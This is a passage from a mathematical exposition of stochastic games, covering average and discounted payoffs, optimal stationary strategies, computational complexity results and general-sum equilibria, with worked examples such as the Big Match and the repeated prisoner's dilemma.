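| go, back | 3(1−λ)/(2−λ) | 3/(2−λ) | 3/2 and 3/2 |
| go, exit | 4(1−λ)² | 4(1−λ) | 4 and 4 |
| stay, back | 1 | 1 + 2λ | 1 and 1 |
| stay, exit | 1 | 4(1−λ) | 1 and 4 |

For λ above 1/2, the optimal pair is "stay, exit". Player 1 takes the certain payoff of 1, and player 2 avoids paying 3 now but must pay 4 at every later step. For λ below 1/2, the optimal pair is "go, back", which is also optimal under the average payoff. Player 1 guarantees an average of 3/2 by going, because she would get 4 if player 2 exited. Player 2 limits her to 3/2 by going back, because she would get only 1 by staying. The average value is 3/2 from states 1 and 2, and 4 from state 3.

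The signs of a few polynomials determine which pair is optimal. If player 1 stays once in state 1 and then returns to "go", her discounted payoff changes by (−λ + 2λ²)/(2−λ). For small λ the term −λ outweighs 2λ², so staying lowers her payoff. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, use this observation to compute a threshold for λ from a lower bound on the size of the first nonzero coefficient of such a polynomial and an upper bound on the sizes of the others.

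The optimal strategies in this game are the same for every discount rate below 1/2, so a patient player doesn't need to know her rate exactly. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* shows that in turn-based games, as in irreducible ones, a single Markov strategy is nearly optimal under all sufficiently close discounting schemes.

### From one player to two

Gimbert and Zielonka (2016) show in *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* that if a way of scoring play guarantees optimal pure stationary strategies in every one-player game, it also guarantees them for both players in every turn-based zero-sum game. The implication holds for any payoff function and for preferences that no payoff function expresses. It also holds within smaller classes of games, such as those without chance.

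For the average payoff, we can prove the reduction by adding choices one at a time. Take a state s where player 1 has at least two actions, and split these actions into two groups, A and B. Let G(A) be the game where she may use only the actions in A at s, and define G(B) in the same way. Suppose we already know that both players have optimal pure stationary strategies in these smaller games. Suppose also that G(A) is worth at least as much to her as G(B) when play starts from s.

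In the full game, player 2 can start with his optimal strategy for G(A), switch to the one for G(B) whenever player 1 picks an action from group B in s, and switch back whenever she picks one from group A. Player 1 then faces a one-player game whose states also record which strategy player 2 is using. She has a pure stationary best reply, which picks the same action at every visit to s.

- If this action is in group A, all of play belongs to G(A), and she gets at most the value of G(A).
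- If it is in group B, play from the first visit to s on belongs to G(B). She then gets at most what G(B) is worth from s, which is no more than G(A) is worth from there. Earlier steps don't affect the average.

Player 1 therefore can't get more than the value of G(A), so her optimal strategy for G(A) is also optimal in the full game. The same argument, applied by splitting one of player 2's states, gives him an optimal pure stationary strategy. It fails when the players move simultaneously, because player 1 may need to mix actions from both groups. In the Big Match, for example, each player has a pure stationary best reply to every stationary strategy of the other, but player 1 has no good stationary strategy.

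### Simultaneous moves without irreducibility

When the players move at the same time, other conditions can replace irreducibility, such as the average value being the same number g from every state. Vrieze notes that the discounted-optimal strategies are then ε-optimal for the average payoff when λ is small. This is because, as in irreducible games, such a strategy guarantees player 1 at least the smallest discounted value, and all discounted values tend to g as λ tends to 0.

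Another condition is that only player 1's actions affect the next state. Each of her pure stationary strategies then determines how often play visits each state, whatever player 2 does. For a given starting state, we can treat the game as a matrix game in which each player picks a pure stationary strategy. Player 2's choice in one state affects only the payoff in that state. His optimal mixture over pure stationary strategies therefore gives the same payoffs as a stationary strategy that randomises separately in each state, which is then also optimal from this starting state. According to Vrieze, a paper by Parthasarathy and Raghavan started the study of special classes of games in the 1980s.

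In games on product state spaces, each player controls a separate part of the state, and the payoff depends on both parts. Flesch, Schoenmakers and Vrieze showed in 2009 that both players have optimal stationary strategies in the zero-sum case.

In the recursive games that Hugh Everett introduced in 1957, all payoffs are 0 until play reaches an absorbing state. Everett proved that both players have stationary ε-optimal strategies for every ε > 0, but a player may have no optimal strategy. An example is Renault's small game with the discounted value 1/(1+√λ), in which play continues until someone picks b, and player 1 then wins 1 for ever unless both picked b at once. If she picks b with a small probability p at every step, she wins with probability 1 if player 2 always picks a, and with probability at least 1 − p against any other strategy. The average value is therefore 1. But if her strategy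 might pick b after some run of a's, player 2 can pick a until that step and then b, and she loses with positive probability. If she never picks b, player 2 can always pick a, and she gets 0. So no strategy guarantees her exactly 1.

### Three coupled equations

When the value depends on the starting state, the ergodic equation has no solution, but players may still have optimal stationary strategies. Vrieze gives an exact test, which uses three vectors v, w₁ and w₂ and requires, in every state s,

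val[ Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) v(s′) ] = v(s)

val₁[ r(s, i, j) + Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) w₁(s′) ] = v(s) + w₁(s)

val₂[ r(s, i, j) + Σ p(s′ | s, i, j) w₂(s′) ] = v(s) + w₂(s).

In val₁, player 1 may use only mixtures that are optimal for her in the first game, while player 2 may use any mixture. In val₂, the restriction applies to player 2 instead. The equations have a solution if and only if both players have optimal stationary strategies. In that case v is the average value, player 1's optimal mixtures in the second game give her an optimal stationary strategy, and player 2's optimal mixtures in the third game give him one.

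Player 1's case shows why a solution is enough. Her mixture is optimal in the first game, so the expected value of v never falls, whatever player 2 does. Summing the second equation over k steps, as for the ergodic equation, then shows that her expected total payoff is at least k·v(starting state) minus a constant.

In the three-state game, v = (3/2, 3/2, 4) and w₁ = w₂ = (0, 3/2, 3) solve the equations. Under the first equation, player 1 can take either action in state 1, since both lead to a state of value 3/2. Under the second, "go" is better because it gives 0 + 3/2, while "stay" gives 1 + 0. In state 2, the first equation alone rules out the exit for player 2.

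In the initial state of the Big Match, where v is 1/2, continuing is player 1's only optimal mixture in the first game, because any chance of stopping lowers the expected v if player 2 picks R. The second equation then requires that

min(0 + w₁, 1 + w₁) = 1/2 + w₁,

which is impossible. The third equation does have a solution, with w₂ = 0, and it gives player 2 his fair coin.

If v is the same number g in every state, the first equation places no restriction on either player, and the other two both become the ergodic equation. So in a finite game whose value doesn't depend on the starting state, both players have optimal stationary strategies exactly when the ergodic equation has a solution. Bewley and Kohlberg (1978), in *On Stochastic Games with Stationary Optimal Strategies*, had already given their own necessary and sufficient conditions for such strategies to exist.

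### A necessary condition on the discounted values

If both players have stationary strategies that are optimal under the average payoff, the discounted value differs from the average value v by at most a constant times λ. Let σ be such a strategy for player 1. Player 2 has finitely many pure stationary replies to σ, and the discounted payoff of each is a rational function of λ that is bounded near λ = 0. Each payoff therefore differs from its limit by at most Cλ for some constant C. The limit is at least v, so σ guarantees at least v − Cλ in the discounted game. Player 2's optimal strategy gives the opposite bound.

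In the three-state game, the discounted value from state 1 is below 3/2 by 3λ/(4−2λ), which satisfies the condition. Renault's game violates it. Its discounted value is about 0.909 at λ = 0.01 and 0.990 at λ = 0.0001, so dividing λ by 100 reduces the gap between the value and 1 only by a factor of about 9. The condition requires Bewley and Kohlberg's series in fractional powers of λ to have no terms with powers strictly between 0 and 1, but the series for Renault's game has a √λ term.

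The condition isn't sufficient. The Big Match meets it, since its discounted values don't depend on λ at all.

### What an optimal strategy implies

Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1998), in *Simplifying Optimal Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove that if player 1 has any optimal strategy, however complicated, she also has a stationary ε-optimal one for every ε > 0 and an optimal Markov strategy. Their construction doesn't require knowing the original strategy, only the value v:

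1. Call a mixture of player 1 safe if the expected v of the next state is at least the current v whatever player 2 does. Call an action of player 2 neutral if it leaves the expected v unchanged against all her safe mixtures.
2. Consider the game in which she may use only safe mixtures and he only neutral actions. If she has an optimal strategy in the original game, the discounted values of this restricted game tend to at least v.
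3. Take her discounted-optimal strategy in the restricted game for a small λ. In every state, mix in a small probability of a safe mixture that uses all the options open to her.

The extra mixture handles player 2's non-neutral actions. Each time he uses one, the expected v rises, and v can't keep rising in a set of states that play never leaves. So against a stationary player 2, play eventually stays in states where he uses only neutral actions, and player 1's strategy earns nearly v there.

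Their two-state example shows that the result can't be improved. In state 1, player 1 picks T or B. T gives her 0 against L. Against R, it gives her 2 and moves play to a state that gives her 2 forever. B gives her 1 against L and 0 against R, and play stays in state 1. The value from state 1 is 1. All her mixtures are safe. Player 2's only neutral action is L, and B is the best reply to it. If she plays T with a small probability p > 0, she gets 1 − p against L and 2 against R. If she never plays T, she gets 0 against R. No stationary strategy is optimal, because none guarantees her 1.

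She can get an optimal Markov strategy by playing the best strategy of the one-step game once, then that of the two-step game, then that of the three-step game, and so on. So she picks T with probability 1/3 at the first step, 3/13 at the second and 1/3 at the third.

The converse of the theorem is false, as Renault's game shows. Together with the examples from the Big Match section, this gives a complete ranking of what player 1 may have at her disposal:

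| Simplest strategies that do as well as any | Example |
|---|---|
| optimal stationary | every turn-based game |
| optimal Markov, and ε-optimal stationary | the game with T and B above |
| ε-optimal stationary, with no optimal strategy | Renault's game |
| ε-optimal Markov, but no good stationary one | the four-state game with value 1 |
| ε-optimal with memory only | the Big Match |

Whether stationary strategies suffice can depend on the starting state. Vrieze shows that player 1 always has an optimal stationary strategy from at least one of the states with the highest value. He also reports a four-state example of Thuijsman's with values 1, 1, 1 and 0, in which stationary strategies guarantee player 1 a payoff of 1 from only one of the three highest-value states and 0 from the other two.

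### Finding the strategies in turn-based games

A turn-based game has finitely many pure stationary strategies, but trying them all becomes impractical, since 50 states with two actions each already give about 10¹⁵ pairs. Checking a single pair is easy, because finding a player's best reply to a fixed strategy is a one-player problem solvable in polynomial time. An optimal strategy is therefore a short proof of what its player can guarantee, so deciding whether the value is at least a given number is in both NP and coNP.

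For decades nobody knew whether it was also in P, even for games without chance, in which play follows a path to a cycle and the payoff is the average around the cycle. In March 2026, Ohlmann noted in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that there was still no deterministic subexponential-time algorithm for these games. That October, OpenAI presented a deterministic algorithm for all turn-based games under the average payoff, including those with chance. It takes about L^(c·log L) steps for an input of L digits, where c is a constant, so its running time is quasi-polynomial. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it among the results of an unreleased internal model. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for simple stochastic games, in which one player tries to reach a target state and the other tries to prevent it. The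 algorithm computes fixed points of maps that, like Shapley's operator, shrink the largest difference between two vectors.

In November 2026, Lu and colleagues gave a polynomial algorithm for games with any fixed number k of random states, meaning states where chance picks the next move. For games without chance (k = 0), this settles the old question. The number of arithmetic operations is N^(c·2^k) for some constant c, where N measures the number of states and moves, and it doesn't depend on the sizes of the payoffs or the probabilities. The algorithm has four parts:

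1. It solves discounted games without chance by keeping one strategy for each player. Each strategy guarantees its owner something, and every round at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees.
2. It handles random states one at a time by replacing each with an absorbing state of unknown value x, and then finds the x that is consistent with the rest of the game.
3. It computes a λ so small that the discounted-optimal pair is also optimal for the average payoff.
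4. It solves a system of linear equations for the average payoffs of that pair.

The third part is delicate because λ may have to be extremely small. Suppose player 1 can collect 1 for ever or enter a random state that pays 0. At each step, play moves from the random state to a state that pays 2 for ever with probability δ. Under the average payoff she should enter, but under discounting she should enter only if λ is below about δ. If δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it takes 100 binary digits to write down, but λ must be smaller than about 10⁻³⁰. Earlier algorithms whose running time grows with 1/λ are then too slow, so Lu and colleagues needed one whose running time doesn't depend on λ. For games with an unlimited number of random states, the best general bound they report is OpenAI's quasi-polynomial one.

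Knowing the value of every state doesn't make it much easier to find the strategies. In the three-state game, player 1 can't tell from the values alone whether to stay or go in state 1. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, prove that any polynomial method for finding optimal strategies from the values in games without chance would yield a polynomial method for solving those games without being given the values. They can transform a game so that every state has the largest value μ of the original, without knowing μ. They can also reverse the signs of all values, and combine two games into one whose value is the average of theirs. Combining a game of value μ with one of value −μ gives a game that has value 0 everywhere, so they can apply a method that needs the values as input.

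Knowing the opponent's optimal strategy doesn't help either, because a best reply to an optimal strategy need not be optimal. Suppose that in state 1 player 1 can stay or go to state 2, with payoff 0 either way, and that in state 2 player 2 must return play to state 1 but can choose whether player 1 gets 0 or −1. The value is 0 from both states, since player 1 can always stay in state 1. Always choosing 0 is optimal for player 2, and always going to state 2 is a best reply to it. But if player 1 always goes, player 2 can choose −1 instead and reduce player 1's average payoff to −1/2.

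Optimal stationary strategies are easy to find from the values and the bias vector together. Dorfman and Zwick describe a pair of equations, one for the values and one for the biases, in which each player compares moves first by the value of the next state and then breaks ties by payoff plus bias. For games without chance, these equations always have a solution, and any moves that are best by this comparison give optimal stationary strategies. Certifying some optimal pairs requires a separate bias vector for each player, just as Vrieze's test has both a w₁ and a w₂.

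## General-sum games with discounting

In a general-sum game, after actions i and j in state s, player 1 receives r₁(s, i, j) and player 2 receives r₂(s, i, j), which can be any two numbers. Shapley's theorem covers only the case r₂ = −r₁, but every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, credit this result to Fink and Takahashi, who each published a proof in 1964. But general-sum games lack a single equilibrium payoff, strategies that guarantee it, and a reliable way to compute it by iteration.

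### The fixed-point proof

Rogers gives a proof for two players. If player 2 uses a stationary strategy τ, player 1 faces a Markov decision process, so she has a stationary best reply. A stationary strategy is a best reply from every starting state exactly when, in each state, it uses only actions that attain the maximum in her optimality equation. The same holds for player 2 against a stationary strategy σ. Let B(σ, τ) be the set of all pairs (σ′, τ′) of stationary strategies where, from every starting state, σ′ is a best reply to τ and τ′ is a best reply to σ. A pair (σ, τ) is an equilibrium if it belongs to B(σ, τ).

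Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that such a pair exists if the sets B(σ, τ) have these properties:

- They are never empty. This follows from the existence of stationary best replies.
- They are convex. If two strategies use only maximising actions, so does any state-by-state average of the two.
- A limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit. This follows from the formula λ(I − (1−λ)P)⁻¹r, which is continuous in both players' strategies.

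The last step needs discounting, since a slight change in strategy can make the average payoff jump. The equilibrium also holds against history-dependent deviations, because a player who faces stationary opponents always has a stationary best reply. The same proof works for more than two players.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, replace the sets with an ordinary function, so that Brouwer's theorem is enough. For each player, let gain(s, a) be what she would gain from state s by playing action a once and then returning to her current strategy π, or 0 if she would lose. The function changes her probabilities to

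new π(s, a) = [π(s, a) + gain(s, a)] / [1 + Σ gain(s, b)],

where the sum runs over all her actions b in s. Suppose this changes nothing, and let G be the sum of the gains in s. Then π(s, a)·G = gain(s, a) for every a. If G were positive, every action she uses would pay more than her current payoff, which is impossible because her current payoff is their average. So G = 0 in every state. No single change of action helps any player, and with discounting it follows that no other deviation helps either.

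### Why the contraction proof fails

The Shapley operator replaces each one-step game with its value. In a general-sum game, the one-step game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so no single value can replace it. A rule that picks one equilibrium doesn't restore the contraction property, since equilibrium payoffs can jump when the payoff tables change slightly.

This can matter even when the players take turns. In a zero-sum turn-based game, both players have optimal pure stationary strategies. Hansen and Nie mention an example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which each of two players controls one state with two actions, and the only stationary equilibrium is mixed. The following game is of this kind.

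| State | Who chooses | Action | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | player 1 | send | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | keep | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let λ = 1/2. Player 1 prefers to send if player 2 sends with probability below 2/5, and player 2 prefers to send if player 1 sends with probability above 2/3. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send. Player 2 then prefers to send too, which makes player 1 prefer to keep, and then player 2 prefers to keep again. So no pure stationary pair is an equilibrium. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 2/5. The payoffs to players 1 and 2 are then (1, 2) from state 1 and (2, 1) from state 2.

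In the one-step game in state 1 built on these payoffs, keeping and sending both give player 1 a payoff of 1, so every mixture is an equilibrium. Player 2 gets 1 if she keeps and 5/2 if she sends, so his payoff can be anything from 1 to 5/2. Only sending with probability 2/3 reproduces his payoff of 2. The players' values alone don't determine how player 1 should mix.

Value iteration starting from 0 does not converge. Its estimate of player 1's value in state 2 approaches the cycle 2.4, 3.2, 0.6, 0.8, although the equilibrium payoff is 2. According to Deng and colleagues, Zinkevich and colleagues showed that no value iteration method can find stationary equilibria in general-sum games.

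The cycle does describe an equilibrium, but one that needs a clock. The players repeat these four steps for ever:

1. Both send.
2. Player 1 sends and player 2 keeps.
3. Both keep.
4. Player 1 keeps and player 2 sends.

Each entry gives a player's action in the state that player controls. At every step, the prescribed action is strictly better than the alternative, given the play that follows. Starting from state 1, player 1 earns 0, 4, 4, 0 and player 2 earns 4, 1, 1, 0 in each round of four steps. Their discounted payoffs are 1.6 and about 2.53, so both do better than in the stationary equilibrium.

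### Several equilibria that don't combine

Suppose two players repeat a game in which they want to match but disagree about how. If both pick a, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both pick b, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. This game has three stationary equilibria:

| Player 1 picks a with probability | Player 2 picks a with probability | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
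|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If each player plays for the equilibrium they prefer, player 1 always picks a, player 2 always picks b, and both get 0 forever. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other.

An equilibrium strategy may also guarantee less than another strategy would. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 expects 2/3, but if player 2 always picks b instead, she gets only 1/3. If she picked a with probability 1/3, she would get 2/3 whatever he does. That mixture isn't part of the mixed equilibrium, because player 2's best reply to it is to always pick b.

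### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. The payoffs, with player 1's listed first, are:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players repeat this game forever. A stationary opponent plays the same way whatever happened before, so a player's current choice has no effect on the opponent's later play. Defecting gives 5 instead of 3 against an opponent who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against one who defects. The only stationary equilibrium is therefore for both players to always defect, which gives each of them 1 per round.

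A trigger strategy cooperates until someone defects and defects for ever after that. If both players use it, each gets 3. A player who defects at some step gets 5 then and at most 1 at every later step, which from that step on is worth

5λ + (1−λ) = 1 + 4λ.

The payoff from deviating is at most 3 if λ ≤ 1/2, and two trigger strategies then form an equilibrium. The threat to defect forever is credible because constant defection is an equilibrium of the remaining game.

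A finite punishment can be enough to deter defection. A player who defects once gains 2 immediately and loses 2 at each following step of mutual defection. If the players return to cooperation after k steps, the threat deters defection when (1−λ) + (1−λ)² + … + (1−λ)^k is at least 1. At λ = 0.4, the sum is 0.96 for two steps, which is slightly too small, and 1.176 for three steps, which is enough.

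Conditioning on the step number alone would not sustain cooperation here, because defecting is still better at every step against an opponent whose choices depend only on the step number. The players need a record of past defections. If the state included that record, the trigger strategy would be stationary, so whether stationary strategies suffice depends in part on what the state contains.

Cooperation is only one of many possible equilibrium outcomes. By the folk theorem, if the players could reach a pair of payoffs by averaging entries of the table, and the pair gives each player more than the other can hold her to, then patient enough players have an equilibrium with those payoffs or payoffs arbitrarily close to them. Game theorists knew this result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can hold the other to 1 by defecting.

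For example, player 1 could defect at every third step while player 2 always cooperates. Her payoffs are then 3, 3, 5 in each round of three steps, and his are 3, 3, 0. If both switch to constant defection after any departure from this schedule, the arrangement is an equilibrium when 1−λ is at least about 0.743. Player 2 is most tempted to defect one step before his payoff of 0. For very patient players, the payoffs are close to 11/3 and 2. Player 2 accepts the smaller payoff because he would get only 1 under constant defection.

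### In a repeated zero-sum game, memory gains nothing

When players repeat a zero-sum matrix game M, each can guarantee the value by playing an optimal one-shot strategy in every round. Every Nash equilibrium therefore gives player 1 a payoff of exactly val[M], even if the strategies depend on past play. Likewise, every equilibrium of a discounted zero-sum stochastic game gives player 1 Shapley's value from each starting state.

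Threats cannot change the equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game. Any arrangement that gives player 1 more than the value gives player 2 less than he can guarantee himself, so he would abandon it. In terms of the folk theorem, the possible payoff pairs have the form (k, −k), and the requirements k ≥ val[M] and −k ≥ −val[M] force k = val[M]. If M has several optimal mixed strategies, the players may still choose among them based on past play, but this doesn't change the payoff.

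### How hard it is to find a stationary equilibrium

Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium of a discounted stochastic game is PPAD-complete. The input is the game and a whole number L. The output must be a stationary strategy for each player such that, from every starting state, no player can gain more than 1/L in total discounted payoff by changing strategy.

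PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Each reduces to a problem about a graph made up of separate paths and loops, where one end of a path is given and the task is to find another end. The graph may be exponentially large, but a short program computes the neighbours of any point. Following the path works but can take exponentially long, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for all such graphs. A PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

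The hardness half of the theorem is easy to prove, because a game with one state and λ = 1 is a one-shot game, and finding an equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is already PPAD-complete. To prove membership in PPAD, Deng and colleagues use their Brouwer function. They show that it changes by at most 11nS²A²R/λ² times the change in the strategies, where n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions and R the largest payoff. An approximate fixed point of the function, with an error of order ε², gives an ε-equilibrium. Finding approximate fixed points of functions like this one is in PPAD, so the equilibrium problem is too, even with many states and an infinite future.

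Exact equilibria can be harder, because they may involve irrational numbers. FIXP is the class of problems that amount to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. Another benchmark is SQRTSUM, which asks whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ ≤ t for given whole numbers. Nobody has shown that it is even in NP, because two such sums might agree to a very large number of digits. These are the results for discounted games, mostly as Hansen and Nie report them:

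| Game | What to find | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| general-sum | stationary equilibrium up to ε | PPAD-complete |
| general-sum, at least three players | exact stationary equilibrium | FIXP-complete |
| general-sum, turn-based, two players | exact stationary equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| general-sum, turn-based, four players | exact stationary equilibrium | SQRTSUM-hard |
| zero-sum | exact optimal stationary strategies | in FIXP, SQRTSUM-hard |
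| zero-sum | values up to ε | in UEOPL |

UEOPL is a subclass of PPAD. Roughly, each of its problems has a single solution, at the end of a path along which some quantity keeps rising.

The difficulty remains even for a weaker equilibrium concept. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action for all players, and no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium in a one-shot game. For Markov games, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the stationary version, which must hold from every state, is PPAD-complete even to approximate. The result holds even with two players, two actions each, a fixed discount rate and only one player who affects the transitions.

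By contrast, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports that algorithms can learn coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time if the mediator's draw may depend on the step number. This dependence helps because it allows backward induction. We can cut the game off after n steps, solve the last step, and work back with a linear program at each step. For a fixed λ, the part we cut off is worth little. A stationary solution must instead agree with its own continuation. The four-step cycle in the game of keeping and sending illustrates the same difference.

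### Turn-based games with two, three and four players

Hansen and Nie proved PPAD membership for two-player turn-based games. They find the players' payoffs first and the strategies afterwards. In a state that player 1 controls, her new value is that of her best action, and player 2's new value may be any number between the lowest and the highest payoff that her best actions give him. In the game of keeping and sending, that range in state 1 was from 1 to 5/2. If this rule can map a pair of value vectors to itself, the pair belongs to an equilibrium, and a linear program then finds the mixed strategies. In the same game, it would find the probability 2/3 from player 2's payoff of 2.

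Finding such vectors requires only addition, multiplication by constants, maxima and minima, which puts the problem in PPAD. For the same reason, if all the numbers in the game are rational, some stationary equilibrium is rational too.

To prove hardness, Hansen and Nie turn logic circuits into games. Each node of a circuit becomes a state, and the probability that its owner picks action 1 represents the node's truth value. To build a NOT gate from u to v, they let the owner of v choose between a fixed payoff (action 1) and moving to u (action 0), where she is rewarded if the other player picks action 1. She moves to u if he probably will and takes the fixed payoff if he probably won't, so action 1 is likely in v when it is unlikely in u. The problem remains PPAD-hard for λ = 1/2, payoffs between 0 and 1 and any error below about 0.0006, even if the two players strictly alternate.

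With a third player, the method for two fails. One player's mixture now has to give the right payoffs to two others at once, so we can't choose their values independently from two ranges. Hansen and Nie construct three-player games in which the only stationary equilibrium is irrational. Three players take turns in a circle, and each may stop the game or pass. In one of these games, with λ = 1/2, the payoffs when a player stops are:

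- 1 to the player who stops,
- −680/7 to the player after her,
- 466/7 to the player before her.

Each player would like the next one to stop, but if the next player passes and the one after that stops, she loses heavily. In the only stationary equilibrium, every player passes with probability

(1612 − 252√2)/1367 ≈ 0.919.

The player who moves first gets 1/2, the one who would move second gets an irrational payoff of about −3.73, and the one who would move third gets 1.

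Replacing the 2 under the root with other whole numbers gives a family of such games. A fourth player then chooses between a fixed payoff and a lottery over games from this family. He receives payoffs in these games but makes no choices in them. Hansen and Nie set the odds so that the lottery is better for him exactly when √a₁ + … + √aₙ > t. Finding his action in any exact stationary equilibrium therefore solves an instance of SQRTSUM.

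### Computing Shapley's values

Exact solutions can be irrational in zero-sum games too. Renault's game, with discounted value 1/(1+√λ), has the value 2 − √2 at λ = 1/2. Approximation is a different matter. Value iteration needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/λ, which is exponential in the length of the input if λ is tiny. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* needs only about

(log(1/(λε)))^(C·log² d)

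operations for d states, error ε and some constant C. It applies even when the players move simultaneously. The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the vector of values. In every round it removes an eighth of each side, from whichever end cannot contain the value. To find a safe end, it solves smaller problems with at most half of the states, holding the others fixed, and combines many weak answers by voting. If approximating Shapley's values were PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. A polynomial algorithm for this approximation is still unknown, and one that worked for all such contractions would also solve simple stochastic games.

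None of these bounds help if λ is so small that even writing it in binary takes exponentially many digits, such as λ = 2^(−2^B). Such rates matter because the discounted values then approximate the average values closely. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, show that the values at these rates still have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A proof of a lower bound consists of a stationary strategy σ for player 1 and a vector L with

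L(s) ≤ λ r(s, σ, j) + (1−λ) Σ p(s′ | s, σ, j) L(s′)

for every state s and every action j of player 2, where r and p average over σ's mixture in s. Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that σ guarantees at least L(s) from each state. A strategy for player 2 and a similar vector prove an upper bound.

L is hard to keep short when different states may have almost equal values. Asadi and Chatterjee start from the exact values that σ guarantees and apply a convex, nondecreasing function f with f(x) ≤ x. Any such f preserves the inequality, so they can choose one whose outputs are sums of a few powers of two.

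## General-sum games scored by average payoff

The fixed-point proof for discounted games requires each player's payoff to change continuously with the strategies. Some average-payoff games meet this condition and still have stationary equilibria. In the others, players may need threats, statistical tests or an agreed timetable to reach an equilibrium.

### Irreducible and unichain games

In a unichain game, every stationary pair has a single invariant distribution q, which depends only on the transitions and changes continuously with the strategies. The vanishing-discount proof therefore works for each player's payoffs separately. Let (σ(λ), τ(λ)) be stationary equilibria of the discounted games, and let them converge to (σ, τ) along a sequence of λ's that tends to 0. For all stationary σ′ and τ′,

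disc₁(σ′, τ(λ)) ≤ disc₁(σ(λ), τ(λ)) and disc₂(σ(λ), τ′) ≤ disc₂(σ(λ), τ(λ)),

where disc₁ and disc₂ are the two players' discounted payoffs. All four terms converge to average payoffs, so neither player can gain by leaving (σ, τ) for another stationary strategy or, as in the zero-sum case, for any other. Vrieze concludes that (σ, τ) is a Nash equilibrium, and the argument is the same for any number of players. Thuijsman, in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, credits earlier proofs to Rogers, Sobel and Federgruen, who published between 1969 and 1978.

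The Perron-Frobenius theorem still gives one invariant distribution for each pair of strategies, but each player k now has a separate average gₖ and bias vector uₖ, in place of the single value g and bias vector u. The ergodic equation becomes a pair of conditions, one for each player. In every state s, the one-step game in which player k's payoff is rₖ plus the expected value of uₖ at the next state must have an equilibrium that pays each player k gₖ + uₖ(s). As with discounting, no monotone operator replaces T.

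For example, suppose that in the two-state game a match in state 1 pays 2 to both players instead of making player 2 pay player 1. If they match with probability z, each averages 2z/(2+z). The game has three stationary equilibria:

| In state 1 | Average for each player | Bias of state 1 over state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both always pick a | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| both always pick b | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| both toss a fair coin | 2/5 | 4/5 |

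The game is irreducible, but its equilibria have different average payoffs. Memory can add more equilibrium payoffs, as trigger strategies do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is also irreducible because it has only one state.

### A turn-based game that needs a threat

In zero-sum turn-based games, stationary strategies are optimal under the average payoff. Thuijsman's survey includes a general-sum turn-based game without a stationary equilibrium:

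| State | Who chooses | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | leave | 4 |
| 1 | player 1 | gamble | 2 or 3, with probability 1/2 each |
| 2 | player 2 | return | 1 |
| 2 | player 2 | wait | 2 |

Both players receive a payoff of 0 in states 1 and 2. States 3 and 4 are absorbing. At every step, state 3 gives 3 to player 1 and −1 to player 2, and state 4 gives them 2 and 1, respectively.

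Suppose player 2 returns with positive probability whenever play is in state 2. If player 1 always gambles, play is certain to reach state 3, so she prefers gambling to leaving, which would give her 2. Player 2 then prefers to wait, because 0 is better than −1. But if he always waits, gambling gives her only 3/2 on average, so she leaves, and he would then do better by returning, which gives him 1. So no stationary pair is an equilibrium from every starting state. Thuijsman shows that for small ε, none is an ε-equilibrium either. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

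Player 2 can solve the problem with a single threat. Player 1 always leaves, and Player 2 returns as long as Player 1 has never gambled but waits forever once she has. Gambling would lower Player 1's payoff from 2 to 3/2. Thuijsman and Raghavan proved in 1997 that threats of this kind give an exact equilibrium in every turn-based game, with any number of players.

### Sorin's game

Simultaneous moves cause a harder problem, because a player who randomises can cheat without playing an obviously forbidden action. The standard example is a variant of the Big Match, often called the Paris Match, that Sorin analysed in 1986. Each entry gives player 1's payoff first.

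| | Player 2 picks L | Player 2 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 continues | 1, 0; play again | 0, 1; play again |
| Player 1 stops | 0, 2 for ever | 1, 0 for ever |

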